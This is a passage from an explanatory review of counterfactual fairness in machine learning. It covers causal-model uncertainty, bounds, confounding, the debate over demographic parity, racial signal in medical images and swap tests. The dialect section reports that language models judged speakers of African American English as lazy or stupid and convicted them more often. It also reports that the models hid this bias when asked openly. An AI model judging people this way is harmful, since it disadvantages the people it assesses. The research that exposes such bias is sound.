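| Residuals | 14% | 18% | 7% | 10% |
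| Percentiles | 11% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Removing the attribute eliminated most of the measured unfairness, and for sex it did better than either counterfactual method. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that sex may have had little connection with reported pain, so errors in estimating the counterfactuals outweighed any benefit. They estimated the counterfactuals behind these figures with their own percentile method, so the figures may favour that method.

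The data are little help in judging how much fairness reduced the benefit to patients, because the estimated benefit of the program's decisions was between 56.9 and 57.5 for every method, including one that chose calls at random.

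## What if the causal model is wrong, or race and sex are not causes?

Nobody can observe the test score that an applicant would have got as a member of another group. That score has to come from a causal model, so a predictor that is counterfactually fair under one model may be unfair if a different model is true. Some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that such a score even exists.

### Models that fit the same data

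In the example population, test scores follow u = r + e, where r is the applicant's group and e is their skill and luck relative to that group. Compare this with a rival model:

- Model 1: u = r + e in both groups.
- Model 2: u = r + e in group 0, but u = r − e in group 1.

In both models, e follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2. The curve is symmetric, so −e has the same distribution as e, and the two models predict the same distribution of test scores in each group. Even an experiment that randomly assigned people to groups couldn't distinguish the models, because each person would still be in only one group.

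The models give different counterfactual scores for the same person. The applicant from group 1 who scored 0.4 would have scored −0.6 in group 0 under Model 1, but 0.6 under Model 2. If Model 1 is true, an employer who hires everyone with u − r above −1 is counterfactually fair. If Model 2 is true, changing applicants' group would reverse the employer's decision for 48% of them.

Model 2 is far-fetched, since it implies that the best performers in one group would have been the worst in the other, but the truth could lie between the two models. If people's positions in the two groups had a correlation of 0.8, the employer's decision would still change for 16% of applicants. The data contain no information about this correlation. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, and write that developers should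 treat them as provisional conjectures.

### Bounds on unfairness

A quantity is identifiable if the causal graph and unlimited data would determine its value. Counterfactual probabilities are usually not identifiable, even when the graph is correct, according to *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025). The simplest example, according to *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), is the probability that the same person would get one outcome in one group and the opposite outcome in the other.

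Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019) prove in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm* that, in models without hidden common causes, the problem arises exactly when the facts used to describe a person include something, such as a test score, that the sensitive attribute affects and that in turn affects the prediction.

A developer can still calculate limits on how much an applicant's group disadvantages them. Suppose an employer hires 80% of applicants who pass a test and 30% of those who fail, whatever their group. An applicant from group 0 who failed has a 30% chance of being hired. If they had been in group 1, they might have passed, so their chance would have been between 30% and 80%. Their disadvantage is therefore between 0 and 50 percentage points. Wu and colleagues' bounds use this kind of reasoning.

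The pass rates narrow the range. If group membership causes the whole difference in pass rates, moving 100 people from group 0 to group 1 would raise the number who pass from 40 to 70. At least 30 of the 60 who failed would then have passed, so those 60 would have had, on average, at least a 55% chance of a job. Their average disadvantage is therefore between 25 and 50 points, which shows that the rule is unfair. *PC-Fairness* (2019) finds the tightest bounds by searching over all possible causal models.

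Wu and colleagues tested their bounds on 100,000 artificial cases generated from a model whose equations they knew. The table shows how many percentage points higher the chance of a favourable decision would be for disadvantaged people with a given profile if they had belonged to the other group.

| Profile | Lower bound | Upper bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 39.9 | 32.8 |
| 2 | 17.7 | 47.1 | 46.7 |
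| 3 | −8.2 | 14.7 | −3.8 |
| 4 | 14.5 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

They allowed a difference of 5 points. The bounds prove that the difference exceeded this limit for profiles 1, 2 and 4. For profile 3, the difference was within the limit, but the bounds are too wide to prove it.

They also used the bounds to correct classifiers, changing decisions until the whole range of possible unfairness lay within the limit. This worked on the artificial data, but the residual method of Kusner and colleagues did not. With logistic regression, it left a 100-point difference for profile 2, the same as with no correction. This was a harsh test of the residual method, which suits variables to which the attribute adds a fixed amount, because these variables were yes-or-no values with randomly chosen equations. Correcting with the bounds also reduced accuracy. On census income data, it lowered a logistic regression's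 accuracy from 77.2% to 69.5%, though a model that used only inputs unaffected by sex did worse, at 66.9%.

### Hidden common causes

These bounds assume that the graph is right, but it may be missing an unmeasured confounder, a variable that affects two others in the graph. Suppose that group 1 is more common in regions with good schools, and that group membership and region each account for half of the one-point gap in test scores between the groups. A developer who overlooks region still subtracts a full point from group 1's scores. In group 0, an applicant from group 1 would have scored half a point lower on the test but avoided the one-point deduction, so their final result would have been half a point higher. With a cut-off of −1, the employer's decision would change for 11% of applicants.

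Kusner and colleagues expect demographic attributes to have no such common causes with the outcome. This is more plausible for sex, which is largely determined by chance at conception, than for race, which is associated with where a child's parents live and what they own.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, study hidden common causes of the inputs. For the law school survey, they proceed as follows:

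1. Fit a model in which race affects college grades and LSAT scores, grades also affect LSAT scores, and the two error terms are unrelated. Train a fair predictor on the residuals.
2. Fit a second model to the same data in which the errors have a correlation of p, as if something like private tutoring had raised both scores.
3. Use the second model to generate the scores each student would have had as a member of another race, and measure how much the fair predictor's output changes.

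They repeat this for many values of p. A developer can also find the smallest p that would cause unacceptable unfairness and ask experts whether a correlation that large is plausible.

Unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from 0, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the first rise and numerical problems caused the second. They found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where they predicted employees' health from three measures of satisfaction at work.

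In both datasets, the fair predictor had a lower unfairness figure than an ordinary model or an unaware one, but the comparison is weak because the figures measure different things. The fair predictor's figure measures how much its predictions change with race, while the other models' figures measure how far their predictions are from the fair predictor's, a difference that could have causes unrelated to race.

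The fair predictor's robustness also comes partly from the algebra. If the equations are linear and race has its own arrow to both scores, a hidden common cause of the scores biases the developer's estimate of how much grades affect the LSAT. It does not bias the estimate of race's total effect on each score, so the residuals remain fair. The hidden factor in the example of regions and schools is more dangerous because it is related to the sensitive attribute itself.

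### Rival models and uncertain graphs

Two experts might disagree about whether being in group 1 adds one point or half a point to a test score. A fair predictor must treat a score of 1 in group 1 like a score of 0 in group 0 if the effect is one point, and like a score of 0.5 in group 0 if it is half a point. A predictor that is fair under both models must therefore treat 0 and 0.5 alike in group 0. By the same argument, it must treat 0.5 and 1 alike, then 1 and 1.5, and so on, so its predictions cannot rise with the test score.

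A compromise is possible if small differences are acceptable. Changing someone's group shifts u − 0.75r by only a quarter of a point, whichever expert is right. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, turn this idea into a training method. Under every model on the developer's list, a change of group may alter a prediction f by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Training adds a penalty for each person and each model:

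max(0, |f(actual data) − f(counterfactual data)| − ε)

They reject the simpler option of averaging the fair predictors from different causal models, because the average could be badly unfair under any one of those models.

For law students' grades, they combined two of Kusner and colleagues' models, one with inferred knowledge and one with residuals. For COMPAS, they used two graphs that differed in some of their arrows. They chose the penalty's weight so that at least 95% of people met the condition under both models. Lowering ε made the grade predictions less accurate. On the COMPAS data, their classifiers were still clearly more accurate than a constant prediction at the strictest δ they tried, 0.1. But the method protects against unfairness only under the models that the developer thought to include.

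Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs, too many for a developer to list by hand. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) use an algorithm to search for graphs that fit the data and obey any constraints the developer sets. They run the algorithm on many random resamples of the data and repeat the fairness audit with every graph it finds. The table shows results for a logistic regression on simulated data with two inputs.

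| Constraint on the graph | Rejections that would become acceptances after a change from group 0 to group 1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0–60% |
| The inputs do not affect group | 57.9% | 50–66.7% |
| Group does not directly affect the first input | 0.4% | 0–6.7% |
| Group does not directly affect the second input | 18.4% | 0–59.2% |

An auditor who wrongly ruled out an arrow from group to the first input would confidently report almost no discrimination, because the interval reflects only differences among the graphs that the constraints allow.

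Valério and colleagues used the COMPAS data to audit a logistic regression that predicted reoffending without using race. The mild assumption that none of the other variables affects race, age or sex was enough to give a clear result. Among white defendants predicted not to reoffend, the model would have changed its prediction for 26.5% if they had been black, with an interval of 24.5% to 29.1%. The audit also assumes linear equations and no hidden common causes, so the real uncertainty is larger than this interval.

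### When the fair variable absorbs bias

The correction method of Generali Lince and colleagues depends on an estimate of each person's latent ability. They tested two kinds of error in that estimate on simulated data. Random noise did little harm. The second error was leakage, in which the estimate absorbs bias from an observed feature X:

estimated ability = (1 − λ) × true ability + λX

Unfairness rose in proportion to λ before levelling off. Meanwhile, the prediction error fell towards zero because the corrected model was returning to the original biased predictions. A developer who watched only accuracy would think the ability estimate was improving.

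They found leakage in the law school data too. When they estimated ability with Kusner and colleagues' causal model, the correction removed more than 99% of the measured gap between black and white students' predicted grades. When they used a neural network that compressed each student's data into a single number, 72% of the gap remained. Adding a penalty that pushed estimated ability towards the same distribution in both groups reduced this to 1%. Both the penalty and Kusner and colleagues' model build in the assumption that the groups are equally able.

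A fairness check may miss the leak because it compares people with the same estimated ability. In the example population, a careless developer might use the test score as the measure of ability. Every unaware model based on that score would then pass, since applicants with equal scores get equal predictions.

### Can someone's race be changed while they stay the same person?

Developers may calculate the wrong counterfactual, and other critics argue that there may be no right one when the attribute is race or sex.

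In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) consider the claim that a university would have admitted an applicant called Nora if she had not been Latina. To judge it, someone has to decide what else about Nora would be different. She might have the same school, address and first language, or she might have grown up in another neighbourhood with different parents. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that there are many ways to decide which imagined world is most similar to ours, and that these can give contradictory answers.

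They also question whether race is something a causal model can manipulate. An arrow in a causal graph should connect a cause to a separate effect. A banknote's power to buy goods is part of what makes it money, not an effect of its being money. Race may be similar. Living in certain neighbourhoods, attending certain schools and facing certain kinds of treatment may be part of what it means to belong to a race in a particular society. If so, it is wrong to draw an arrow from race to neighbourhood as if one caused the other, and it makes no sense to change Nora's race and then work out what would happen to the rest of her life.

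The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that the counterfactual model is the wrong way to detect discrimination in both law and social science. Kasirzadeh and Smart write that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann built on this argument in 2020 and suggested that researchers may need constitutive diagrams, which show what makes up a category instead of what it causes.

Kusner and colleagues' method recalculates everything that race affects, so Kasirzadeh and Smart are wrong to describe counterfactual fairness as changing someone's race while everything else about them stays the same. But the problem of identity remains, because the method still keeps the person's background variables the same. In the example population, it assumes that an applicant who is 0.3 points less skilled than their group's average would also be 0.3 points below average in the other group. If the critics are right,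 there may be no fact that makes this true or false.

The objection is stronger for some arrows in the causal graph than for others. Growing up in a particular community may well be part of belonging to a race rather than an effect of it. A landlord's refusal to rent someone a flat looks much more like an effect, and the landlord's belief about the person's race could be its cause.

### What the replies save and give up

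Kusner and colleagues think it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For Nora, these might include a different surname on the application, a better-funded school and a home in another neighbourhood.

This reply lets the definition cover disadvantages from long before the application, without requiring anyone to change race as a whole. But the developer now has to decide which changes to include. Suppose half of the one-point gap in the example population's test scores comes from unequal schools and half from family traditions of training for this work. The fair adjustment is half a point if the developer counts only schools, and a full point if the developer also counts traditions. Data can't determine which changes to include,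 so the developer faces much the same moral choice as in path-specific fairness, where someone must decide which effects of the attribute are unfair.

A different reply is to change only how other people perceive someone's race. In a résumé experiment, researchers send employers applications that are identical except for the name and compare the responses. Kusner and colleagues interpret such experiments as interventions on one aspect of race, "race perception". Anyone can repeat the experiment without having to imagine what the applicant would have been like as a member of another race. A name may also suggest age or social class, but researchers can choose names to limit this.

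The experiment can reveal direct discrimination, but it gives up most of what counterfactual fairness was meant to achieve. Because the rest of the résumé stays the same, the experiment doesn't measure any disadvantage already reflected there. The equivalent test for an automated system changes only r. Every unaware model passes this test, while a predictor that uses u − r fails it.

Researchers could extend the idea to earlier stages of life and ask how teachers or landlords would have treated the same person if they had perceived that person's race differently. That would bring some of the earlier disadvantages back into the analysis. But each stage adds another guess about how the person's life would have gone, and the developer again needs a causal model that the data can't fully confirm.

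A developer who accepts the philosophical objection can still calculate u − r, but the result only measures how well an applicant did compared with others in their group. It doesn't describe who they would have been in another group. The developer would need another reason to think ranking people this way is fair.

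## Is counterfactual fairness more than equal selection rates?

In the example population, adversarial training and the residual method both led to the rule of subtracting r from the test score and hiring everyone above −1. Adversarial training was set up only to achieve demographic parity and needed no causal graph. If pursuing parity always led to the same rule as the residual method, developers could drop the causal model and avoid the doubts that come with it.

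Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, meaning equal selection rates across groups, and that a trivial change makes any predictor with parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness with Kusner, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that neither claim is true in general.

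### From counterfactual fairness to parity

The argument for the first claim has three steps:

1. If a predictor is counterfactually fair, moving everyone in group 0 to group 1 would leave the distribution of their predictions unchanged.
2. If the background variables are independent of group, the people moved from group 0 would look just like the real group 1.
3. The real groups 0 and 1 therefore have the same distribution of predictions, which is demographic parity.

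The argument depends on the independence in step 2. Rosenblatt and Witter infer it from the causal models they know of, none of which has an arrow into the sensitive attribute. They also defend it on moral grounds, because without it a person's inherent worthiness would depend on race or gender.

Silva agrees that the first claim holds under this assumption if the predictor uses only the background variables. But the definition also lets a predictor use causes of the attribute, such as a mother's race, which are correlated with it. Path-specific versions of the definition also don't guarantee parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that the original definition implies parity in the Berkeley case if there are no hidden common causes. Berkeley's unequal admission rates would then violate the original definition, though a path-specific version could allow them.

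### From parity to counterfactual fairness

In their second proof, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and call its prediction the latent variable. They then define a new predictor that outputs this variable. Changing someone's group doesn't change the latent variable, so it doesn't change the new prediction.

The example population shows what is wrong with this. Suppose an employer scores group 0 by u − r but group 1 by −(u − r), and hires everyone above −1. Scores in both groups follow the same bell curve, so the employer hires 76% of each group and parity holds exactly. But the employer has reversed the ranking within group 1. Someone in group 1 with a test score of 3 gets −2 and is rejected, though in group 0 they would have scored 2 and been hired. Someone in group 1 with a test score of −1 gets 2 and is hired. Of the people hired from group 1,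 71% would do well, compared with 76% if the employer picked at random.

Under their proof, Rosenblatt and Witter would call this rule counterfactually fair by treating the reversed score as the latent variable. This means adopting the implausible rival model in which a change of group reverses everyone's standing. They choose a causal model to suit the predictor, whatever the predictor does. Silva calls this error reification, which means treating a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause.

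Rosenblatt and Witter write that they start with only a predictor and can build their own causal model, and they acknowledge that parity may not be enough once someone else has fixed the model. So the second theorem is true in a sense, but it doesn't help the applicant with a test score of 3.

Silva gives a counterexample that doesn't need a perverse employer. Suppose we standardize a normally distributed score within each group, so that parity holds, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores a person would get in the two groups. Someone with a standardized score of x in one group would on average get ρx in the other, with a variance of 1 − ρ². The predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1, and no experiment can measure ρ. Silva does accept the narrower result that if group membership adds the same constant to everyone's score and the predictor is linear, parity forces the predictor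 to depend only on u − r. This is why the two methods agreed in the example population.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still cites the claim of equivalence as an established result, despite the reply, and rejects counterfactual fairness partly on that basis.

### Keeping people in order

Rosenblatt and Witter propose a further requirement that would rule out the reversed score. A fair predictor should rank the members of each group in the same order as the original, unfair one. They give two simple methods that do this:

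- Listing 1 measures how many standard deviations a person's original prediction is from their group's average, then converts that to the scale of the whole population.
- Listing 2 finds a person's percentile within their group and gives them the prediction at the same percentile of the whole population.

Either method ranks people by u − r when applied to the aware model in the example population. With a single score, requiring both parity and the original order within each group leaves only one ranking, by percentile within the group. That ranking is counterfactually fair if people would keep their percentile in the other group, so requiring both reintroduces a causal assumption without stating it.

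The original order may also be unfair within a group. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues point out that a university could satisfy parity by admitting only the women who had faced fewer barriers. If barriers had lowered the other women's test scores, preserving the order would keep them ranked below the women who were admitted.

Rosenblatt and Witter also construct a case in which a counterfactually fair predictor does not preserve the order in which it ranks people. A coin toss decides which of two people is charming. The predictor favours charming people if they are short and charmless people if they are tall. Each person has a 50% chance of success at either height, so the predictor is counterfactually fair, yet a change of height always reverses which of the two it favours. Silva objects that counterfactual fairness was never meant to handle cases like this one, where two people's traits depend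 on each other. The case also depends on the definition comparing probabilities. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) describes a common assumption under which each person's data determine a single counterfactual value. If the observer could infer who was charming, the predictor would fail the definition.

### The law school comparison

Rosenblatt and Witter used the law school survey to compare their two methods with Kusner and colleagues' three levels. They divided students into four groups by race and sex and tested whether each method's predictions differed between the groups. A p-value near zero is strong evidence of a difference.

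| Method | Prediction error | p-value for differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.881 | below 0.001 |
| "Level 1" | 0.933 | below 0.001 |
| Level 2 | 0.936 | 0.95 |
| Level 3 | 0.908 | below 0.001 |
| Listing 1 | 0.919 | 0.98 |
| Listing 2 | 0.921 | 0.998 |

Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that the two listings outperform all three existing algorithms. That conclusion is justified for level 2, which also achieved parity but made slightly larger errors. Level 3 was more accurate than either listing, so the listings outperform it only if parity counts as part of the score. For level 1, Rosenblatt and Witter substituted an unaware model because inputs unaffected by race or sex are so rare. Silva objects that Kusner and colleagues designed level 1 as the opposite of unawareness.

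Level 3's residuals still differed between the groups, so they can't be the independent background variables that the method assumes. Silva rightly concludes that the causal model is wrong and that this isn't evidence against the definition. But a developer could compare residuals between groups to catch a bad model before relying on it.

In the comparison, Kusner and colleagues' methods also ranked 40 Black men very differently than the full regression model did. Silva replies that methods using different information will naturally disagree when the data predict grades so poorly. To illustrate this, Silva took samples of 40 Black students and compared the full model's ranking with the ranking by actual first-year grades. Those rankings also matched poorly, so there is little reason to preserve the model's order.

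### Who gets into the data

Even the first claim can fail when the data cover only some people. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) had proved that claim a few months before Rosenblatt and Witter, but they argue in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that its independence assumption is suited to a randomized trial. For the law school data, the assumption means that if the men who applied had been born female, they would have looked just like the women who applied. But some of those men might never have taken the entrance exam. Similarly, most men at college in the 1950s would probably not have gone if they had been women.

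Suppose that only people with a test score above 0 in the example population apply for the job. Applicants from group 0 reached that score without the extra point, so they are more strongly selected. An employer who hires every applicant with u − r above 1 is counterfactually fair, because anyone hired would also have applied and been hired if they had belonged to the other group. Yet this employer hires 48% of applicants from group 0 and 32% of those from group 1. Equalizing these rates would make the decisions counterfactually unfair.

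Selection also biases the residual method. Among these applicants, the groups' average test scores differ by only 0.45 points, so an employer who fits the method to them will subtract less than half of the true one-point effect.

Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a law school applicant whose disability halves the time they can study. Anyone who gets good grades despite that is probably exceptional, but a model fitted only to applicants would treat them as an average applicant without the disability. In reply, Silva assumes that the disability never raises anyone's score and compares this candidate with a non-disabled one who has the same score. The disabled candidate would have scored at least as high without the disability, and the other would have scored no higher with it. A predictor that rises with both the actual and the counterfactual score therefore can't rank the disabled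 candidate lower.

The hiring example supports both sides. Subtracting 0.45 favours the group 0 applicant over a group 1 applicant with the same test score, as Silva's argument requires, but the adjustment is too small, as Fawkes and colleagues warn. Silva recommends their paper and agrees that selection is a serious problem, but treats it as a problem for causal modelling in general.

### Different biases, different measures

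If the link with parity depends on how the data arose, other data might link counterfactual fairness to other measures. Anthis and Veitch (2023) work this out in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* for three kinds of bias:

- **Wrong labels.** Race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether someone commits it. Counterfactual fairness then corresponds to demographic parity.
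- **Selection by outcome.** Both illness and wealth affect who gets a laboratory test. The corresponding measure is equalized odds.
- **Selection by inputs.** Both financial records and group affect who borrows from a bank, and the records determine who repays. The corresponding measure is calibration.

To illustrate the second case with invented numbers, suppose that among patients who get tested, 20% of the rich and 40% of the poor are ill, because poor patients get tested only when they have clear symptoms. A blood marker that wealth does not affect is positive in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. Predicting illness from the marker is counterfactually fair and has the same error rates for both groups, but it flags 26% of the rich patients and 42% of the poor ones.

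Anthis and Veitch artificially added each bias to census income data with a simulated sensitive attribute. For each person, their predictor averages an aware model's predictions under the two group labels, weighted by group size. The table shows the predictor's remaining gaps in percentage points.

| Bias added | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.05 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
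| Selection by outcome | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection by inputs | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In each row, only the measure that theory predicts has a gap near zero. A developer who knows which bias is present could therefore use an ordinary group measure to look for counterfactual unfairness.

One of the result's two important conditions is that group membership must not affect the true outcome. In the example population, this holds if group 1's extra point is undeserved on both the test and the performance review, meaning the labels are wrong. If the point reflects real skill, the result doesn't apply.

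The other condition, called faithfulness, is that no causal effects cancel exactly. The reversed score violates this condition because r affects the score both directly and through the test, and the two effects cancel in the overall distribution. Silva notes that training a predictor for parity can produce this kind of cancellation. So a large gap in the right measure is good evidence of counterfactual unfairness, but a small gap is weak evidence of fairness if the developer trained the model to remove the gap.

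Generali Lince and colleagues offer a stricter test. They prove that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to parity among people with the same latent ability, provided that this ability can be determined from the data and the counterfactual redraws chance events. The reversed score fails such a test because, among people one point more skilled than their group's average, it averages 1 in group 0 and −1 in group 1.

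They simulated a similar case, in which a feature rose with ability in one group and fell with it in the other. Enforcing overall parity removed the gap between the groups but left a quarter of the original counterfactual unfairness. On the law school data, their own correction had removed nearly all the unfairness under Kusner and colleagues' causal model. Enforcing overall parity removed 91% of it, with almost the same accuracy, so it was a decent substitute there if that causal model is right.

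### Would anyone want the resulting decisions?

A different objection concerns the policy's effects on people and applies even if the causal model is correct. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* considers a college that wants students who will graduate and also values diversity. Its decision makers disagree about how much diversity is worth, but agree on how to rank applicants within each racial group. The paper proves that for almost every distribution of applicants, if the college adopts a counterfactually fair policy, there is another policy with no more places that all the decision makers would prefer.

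In the paper's simulation, a third of 100,000 applicants belong to a group with fewer educational opportunities, and the college can admit half of all applicants. The best counterfactually fair policy is a lottery that gives everyone a 50% chance. Other policies would both admit more students from the disadvantaged group and produce more graduates.

To see why the result is a lottery, suppose the applicant with the best chance of admission has a 70% chance. Counterfactual fairness requires this to equal the average chance over all the test scores they might have had in the other group. Nobody has more than 70%, so the average can reach 70% only if every one of those scores also brings 70%. If every applicant could have had any score in the other group, everyone must have the same chance. If the data also included age, which race doesn't affect, the college could choose between applicants,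 but only by age.

The paper notes an exception when changing race shifts every test score by the same constant, as it does in the example population. There, the rule u − r > −1 uses a separate cut-off for each group, and no rule that hires the same number of people would hire both more good workers and more members of group 0. But if people's positions in the two groups had a correlation of 0.8 instead of 1, only a lottery would be exactly fair.

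Few developers would insist on exact fairness if it reduced accuracy that much. Generali Lince and colleagues show that, under their version of the definition, if a developer accepts a share α of the original unfairness, the best predictor's squared error rises by only (1 − √α)² of the increase that full fairness would cause. Tolerating a quarter of the unfairness thus avoids three quarters of that increase.

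Counterfactual fairness may also reduce accuracy less than it appears to. In Anthis and Veitch's experiment with wrong labels, the counterfactually fair model was less accurate than the aware model on the biased labels (77.0% compared with 82.8%) but more accurate on the correct ones (82.0% compared with 80.3%). This doesn't address the college example, though, where race affects students' preparation and preparation really affects graduation.

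Silva argues that counterfactual fairness limits what information a prediction may use but leaves the later decision open. For example, a college could predict grades fairly and then reserve places for particular groups. Silva thinks anyone who expects the definition to settle how to allocate places has misunderstood it. This is a reasonable way to use the method, but it no longer guarantees that the decision itself is counterfactually fair to the person who receives it. Silva also concedes that the original paper sometimes uses the terms "prediction" and "decision" interchangeably.

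Silva also questions why the applicant should bear the whole risk of failure. If prejudice makes a business owner more likely to default, a bank that lends anyway may leave the owner in debt. Public or charitable funds could cover part of that loss, and a university could make it easy for struggling students to transfer to a more suitable course. The college model treats each applicant's chance of graduating at a given college as fixed, so it leaves out such remedies.

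The paper behind the welfare objection recommends choosing the policy with the best expected results and counting diversity as one of them. The college would still need causal reasoning to predict what happens to the people it admits and rejects, and its staff would have to agree on how many graduates they would give up for a more diverse class.

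## Can a system that reads text or images be made blind to group?

To apply fairness through unawareness, a developer deletes the column that holds the sensitive attribute. CVs and X-rays have no such column. A CV can reveal someone's sex through a first name or a pronoun, and their race through a college or a turn of phrase. An X-ray is a grid of brightness values, and to remove race from it a developer would first have to know which pixels to change.

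### Race in medical images

Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks that did this with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, even when the images came from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

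The obvious explanations did not account for this. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, made little difference. In most cases, one ninth of the image was almost as informative as the whole.

Degrading the images did not hide race either. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 × 160 pixels and was still better than chance at 4 × 4. It was 0.74 to 0.80 for images with added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 for blurred ones. One filter removed so much of the image that the radiologists on the team could not tell it was an X-ray, yet the networks still predicted race well. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that "colorblind" image models may be impossible and recommended checking each model's results by race instead.

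Later research suggests that part of the signal comes from how hospitals take the images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite evidence that the X-ray view contributes a great deal and that race can be identified from just a count of the pixels at each brightness. *RadDiff* (2026) also attributes race prediction from chest X-rays largely to non-biological differences. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that predictions of age and sex worked across hospitals, while predictions of race were weaker and transferred poorly. This is hard to reconcile with the X-ray networks, which did transfer, unless the hospitals in those studies took X-rays in similar ways.

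The signal also varies between parts of the body. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, analysed 1.3 million microscope slides of tissue from 257,322 patients. The AUC for predicting race averaged 0.66 across 25 organs, from 0.53 for the pancreas to 0.79 for skin. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

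### Readable does not mean used

A diagnostic model may contain information about race without relying on it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested this with 230,697 chest X-rays from one hospital. They used six existing image models to turn each X-ray into a representation, then trained simple classifiers on these representations to detect ten findings, such as pneumonia. Next, they removed from the representations whatever a linear model could use to predict a given attribute, retrained the classifiers and measured the drop in AUC.

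Race was easy to predict from the representations (AUC 0.83), but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by only 0.0015. Removing heart failure, which was harder to predict (AUC 0.77), lowered it by 0.018, twelve times as much. Diagnostic AUC differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, and removing race together with related heart conditions did not narrow that gap, so making these classifiers blind to race in this way would not have made them fairer. However, the method removed only linear information about race, and a nonlinear probe could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91.

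Such gaps can affect care. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a leading chest X-ray model missed disease more often in groups such as Black women, and that its disparities were consistently larger than radiologists'.

Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, erased age and sex from the representations of six image models, and disease predictions became less accurate in all 12 combinations of model and disease data. The classifiers might have treated older-looking eyes as diseased, or glaucoma and ageing might change the eye in similar ways, so that erasing age also erased signs of disease. To find out which, Sharma paired each diseased patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex. Among these pairs, erasure no longer detectably reduced accuracy, so the classifiers had been using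 age and sex as shortcuts.

Developers can also remove parts of the image that a diagnosis does not need. Sutariya and Petersen trained a diagnostic network on chest X-rays cropped to a box around the lungs. On images from a different hospital, the AUC for reading race from the network's representation fell from 0.62 to 0.59, while diagnostic AUC hardly changed. Blacking out everything outside the lungs lowered the AUC for race to 0.57, but it also lowered diagnostic AUC from 0.74 to 0.70. Neither method made much difference on images from the hospital that supplied the training data.

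### Judging people by their dialect

Deleting names and pronouns from a text does not change how the person writes. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. For example, "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". They also used tweets in each dialect that were not translations of each other. They gave the texts to 12 versions of five language models and asked about the writers without mentioning race.

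The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Several models associated them with "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the most common stereotypes of African Americans in a 1933 survey. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When defendants were guilty of murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English. Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects and texts with errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard English could not explain the results.

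When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. Developers had trained both models on human ratings of their answers, which improved their answers when the group was named but had no clear effect on their response to the dialect. Larger models showed more prejudice against the dialect than smaller ones. The trials were artificial, and GPT-4 was the newest model in the study, so the figures may not hold for current models.

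A developer could translate every text into standard English before a model scores it. But people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different topics, so a translation could still reveal a writer's group.

### Swap tests

A swap test changes a name or an identity term in a text and compares the model's outputs. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) applied one to a model that rates how toxic online comments are. The model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Words such as "gay" had often appeared in toxic comments in the training data.

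If f(x) is the score of a text x, and x′ is the same text with one identity term swapped for another, the test measures

gap = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

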